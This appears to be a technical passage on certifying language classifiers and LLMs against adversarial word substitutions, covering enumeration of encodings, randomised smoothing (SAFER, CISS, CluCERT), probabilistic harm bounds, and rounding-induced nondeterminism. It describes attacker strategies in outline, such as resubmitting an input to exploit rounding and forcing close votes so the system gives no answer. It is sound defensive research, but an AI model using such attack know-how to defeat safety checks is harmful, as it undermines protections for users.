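An example with nine reachable encodings needs nine runs of the classifier, however many layers the classifier has. Most SST-2 sentences have fewer encodings, so nine runs for each of the 1,821 test sentences, or 16,389 in total, is a reasonable allowance.

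By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that it reads. For a model with 100 billion parameters and inputs of 100 tokens, including the instructions, one run takes 2 × 10^13 operations and all 16,389 runs take about 3.3 × 10^17. Hardware that sustains 10^15 operations per second would finish them in about five and a half minutes.

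Enumeration doesn't use the weights, so it also works on a model that we can only query through a company's interface. Document length is a bigger obstacle than model size. If one word in fifty has two possible encodings, a 1,000-word document contains about twenty such words and has about a million encodings. Each run processes at least 1,000 tokens, so testing one document would take at least 2 × 10^20 operations, or more than two days on the same hardware.

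The exact figure could be low, since the encoding lowered BERT's standard accuracy by about ten points. A larger model might recover more of the missing information from context, or it might do worse if it was not trained on encoded text.

### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing is another method that works without the weights. It replaces the classifier with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, classifying each copy and returning the most common label. A small change to the input changes these copies only slightly, so it can move the vote by only a limited amount.

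*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies this to word substitutions. Each word gets a list of similar words, and every word in the text is replaced with a random member of its list. Suppose an attacker replaces "films" with "movies", and their lists are the same size and share 90% of their members. We can then pair the random draws for the two words so that they agree 90% of the time. If the attacker changes several words, the chance that all the draws agree is at least the product of the overlaps. If Q is the smallest product the attacker can reach, no label's share of the vote can change by more than 1 − Q.

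The correct label starts with some lead over the next label, and the attacker can lower its share by 1 − Q while raising the other's by the same amount. The vote is therefore certified if

lead > 2(1 − Q)

With two changed words and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.9, Q is 0.855, so a lead of more than 29 points is enough. With fifty changed words and an overlap of 0.98 each, Q falls to 0.36 and the required lead is 127 points, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 100 points.

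Ye and colleagues can certify long reviews because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. They group words by linking synonyms and following the links, just as robust encodings form connected components by linking words that share a typo. In a group of up to 100 words, every word gets the whole group as its list, so the overlap is 1 and substitutions within the group don't change the smoothed classifier's vote. In larger groups, each word's list contains the 100 members closest to it.

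The maximum list size controls the same trade-off between stability and fidelity. These are results for a convolutional network on the IMDB film reviews:

| Maximum list size | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT and a maximum of 100, certified accuracy rose to 87.35%, compared with 79.74% for the IBP-trained network of Jia and colleagues. Plain BERT's accuracy fell from 91% on standard inputs to 20.1% under attack.

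SAFER's lead over IBP depends on which substitutions the attacker may use. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more demanding table of substitutions, SAFER certified 69.2% of IMDB reviews, barely more than the 68.6% for shallow IBP. On Yelp reviews, IBP certified 83.8% and SAFER 80.6%.

Their own method, CISS, combines the two approaches. A shallow network turns the text into a vector, and IBP limits how far any permitted substitution can move that vector, which works well because there are few layers. They then add random noise to the vector and let BERT vote on the results. With noise of standard deviation σ, a label that wins a share p of the votes is safe as long as the vector moves by no more than

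σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ = 1 and p = 97.5%, that distance is 1.96. CISS certified 76.5% on IMDB and 90.6% on Yelp, so BERT's depth is no obstacle when the bounds stop before it begins.

### What the certificate for a vote guarantees

We can't count every possible random alteration, so we estimate the shares from a sample. Zhao and colleagues use 50 samples to pick the leading label and another 30,000 to compute a lower limit for its share. They set the limit so that each certificate is correct with at least 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky sample, not the share of alterations that let an attacker succeed.

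If none of the 1,821 sentences in the SST-2 test set were certifiable, we would expect at most two false certificates at 99.9% confidence, or 18 at 99%. These errors would hardly affect the overall accuracy, but we wouldn't know which certificates were wrong.

Small samples also limit what we can certify. If all n votes agree, the lower limit on the share at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100 votes, this is only 93.3%, so with σ = 1 the certificate covers movements of up to 1.5. For 30,000 votes, the limit is 99.98%, and the certified distance rises to 3.5.

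This makes smoothing slow on large models. At 30,050 runs per text, the 1,821 sentences would take nearly 13 days on the hypothetical model and hardware above, compared with five and a half minutes for enumeration. Its advantage over enumeration is that the number of runs doesn't depend on how many versions of the text the attacker can choose from.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, so it gives no protection if we deploy the original model without the vote. It applies to a vote over every possible random alteration, while the deployed system uses only a sample. Suppose the correct label of a certified text has 90% of the full vote, and an attacker can lower this to 51%. The full vote is still correct, but a sample of 100 votes fails to give the correct label a majority about 46% of the time. CISS gives no answer when the sampled vote is too close, which avoids most wrong answers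 but lets an attacker stop the system from answering.

### Smoothing a language model

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind the synonym encoding) adapts smoothing to large language models. A language model first reduces the text to its most informative words. CluCERT then creates versions of the reduced text by keeping a random selection of these words and replacing the others with similar ones. It discards versions whose meaning seems to have drifted and takes a vote over the language model's answers to the rest.

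The certificate counts how many words an attacker may change. If the shortened text has n words and s of them stay in place, the chance that at least one of d changed words is among those s is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. Only then should the attacker's words influence the answer, so no share of the vote can change by more than Δ. With n = 20 and s = 4, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. With two possible answers, the correct one needs a share above 0.5 + Δ. This means 70% for one changed word and 87% for two, while three can't be certified even if the vote is unanimous.

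This argument requires the replacements to depend only on the words that stay in place. If CluCERT picks a synonym of the word it is replacing, a word the attacker changed can still influence the result, and the proof needs a further step. Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliably the replacements preserve meaning. A lower factor gives more generous certificates, so their soundness depends on the value chosen.

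To discard the drifted versions, Wang and colleagues group the versions by meaning and keep the largest group. They prove that this improves the certificate if it raises the correct answer's share and lowers every other answer's share, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

The certificate covers only changes to the shortened text. Editing the original might change which words the language model keeps, so one edit could alter several words of the shortened version. A certificate for two changes to the shortened text therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to two changes in what the user typed.

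### When the output is text

So far the model's output has been a label, which we can compare with the correct one. If the model writes an answer, many different texts may be acceptable, so we need a checker that marks each one as acceptable or not. The checker could be a list of banned words, another model or a person. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, we can still use enumeration by generating one answer for each reachable encoding and checking them all.

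Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and robustness is no longer a yes-or-no property of an input. We could instead count a prompt as robust if the highest probability of an unacceptable answer over all reachable encodings is below some threshold.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound this probability for a single prompt. The ordinary way is to generate many answers and count the harmful ones. If none of n answers is harmful, the upper limit at 99% confidence is

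1 − 0.005^(1/n)

For 1,000 harmless answers this is about 0.53%. To show that the probability is below one in a million, we would need about 5.3 million harmless answers.

If the sample contains no harmful answer, as is usual for rare harms, the lower limit is zero. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harmful answers directly. The model gives the probability of each token, so we can calculate the probability of any answer by multiplying its token probabilities. If a search finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0002, the total probability of harm is at least 0.0005. This limit has no sampling error, however we found the answers. Nazeri and colleagues also treat an answer as harmful once its beginning is harmful, so the probability of a short harmful beginning includes all its possible continuations.

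They find such answers by steering the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful responses. The steering only guides the search, and the probabilities come from the unaltered model. A poor search gives a looser lower bound, but the bound is still valid.

The bound is a lower limit on how unsafe the model is. Like a successful attack, it can prove that a model fails a safety threshold but not that it meets one. In principle, the same calculation could prove safety by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers until almost no probability is left unaccounted for. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens, and the probability is usually spread over far too many of them to add up.

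All these bounds cover only the answers that the checker marks as harmful. If it misses half of the harmful answers, weighted by probability, the true chance of harm is twice the one we bound. The chance of harm also depends on sampling settings such as temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompt and found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

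Their bound does not cover altered versions of the prompt, but we could use an encoding to extend it to them. If the permitted alterations led to only nine encodings, we could generate 1,000 answers to each and divide the allowed error of 1% by nine. If all 9,000 answers were harmless, we could conclude with 99% confidence that no permitted alteration raises the chance of harm above 0.75%. Without the encoding, we would need a separate sample for every altered version of the prompt.

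### When the same input gives different answers

We can turn off random sampling by always choosing the most likely token, but the answers may still vary. Szász and colleagues found that rounding can depend on how many inputs a computer processes together. A company that serves many users may process the same prompt in differently sized groups at different times. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

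Enumeration proves robustness only if the classifier always gives the same label to the same input. Suppose rounding makes it mislabel a particular encoding in 1% of runs. A single test would miss the problem 99% of the time, but an attacker who submits that encoding 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the runs are independent.

A company could avoid this by testing its own classifier under its exact deployment conditions, but a customer using the model through an interface usually can't do that. Alternatively, we could require a larger margin to allow for rounding, as Murray does, but we would need access to the scores and a bound on the rounding error.

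If neither is possible, we can treat the answer as random and test each encoding many times, as for generated text. The result is then a statistical bound, even for a classifier with only two labels. Smoothing already works this way, and its proof allows the model itself to be random, provided that the chance of each answer depends only on the model's input and stays the same between the test and deployment.
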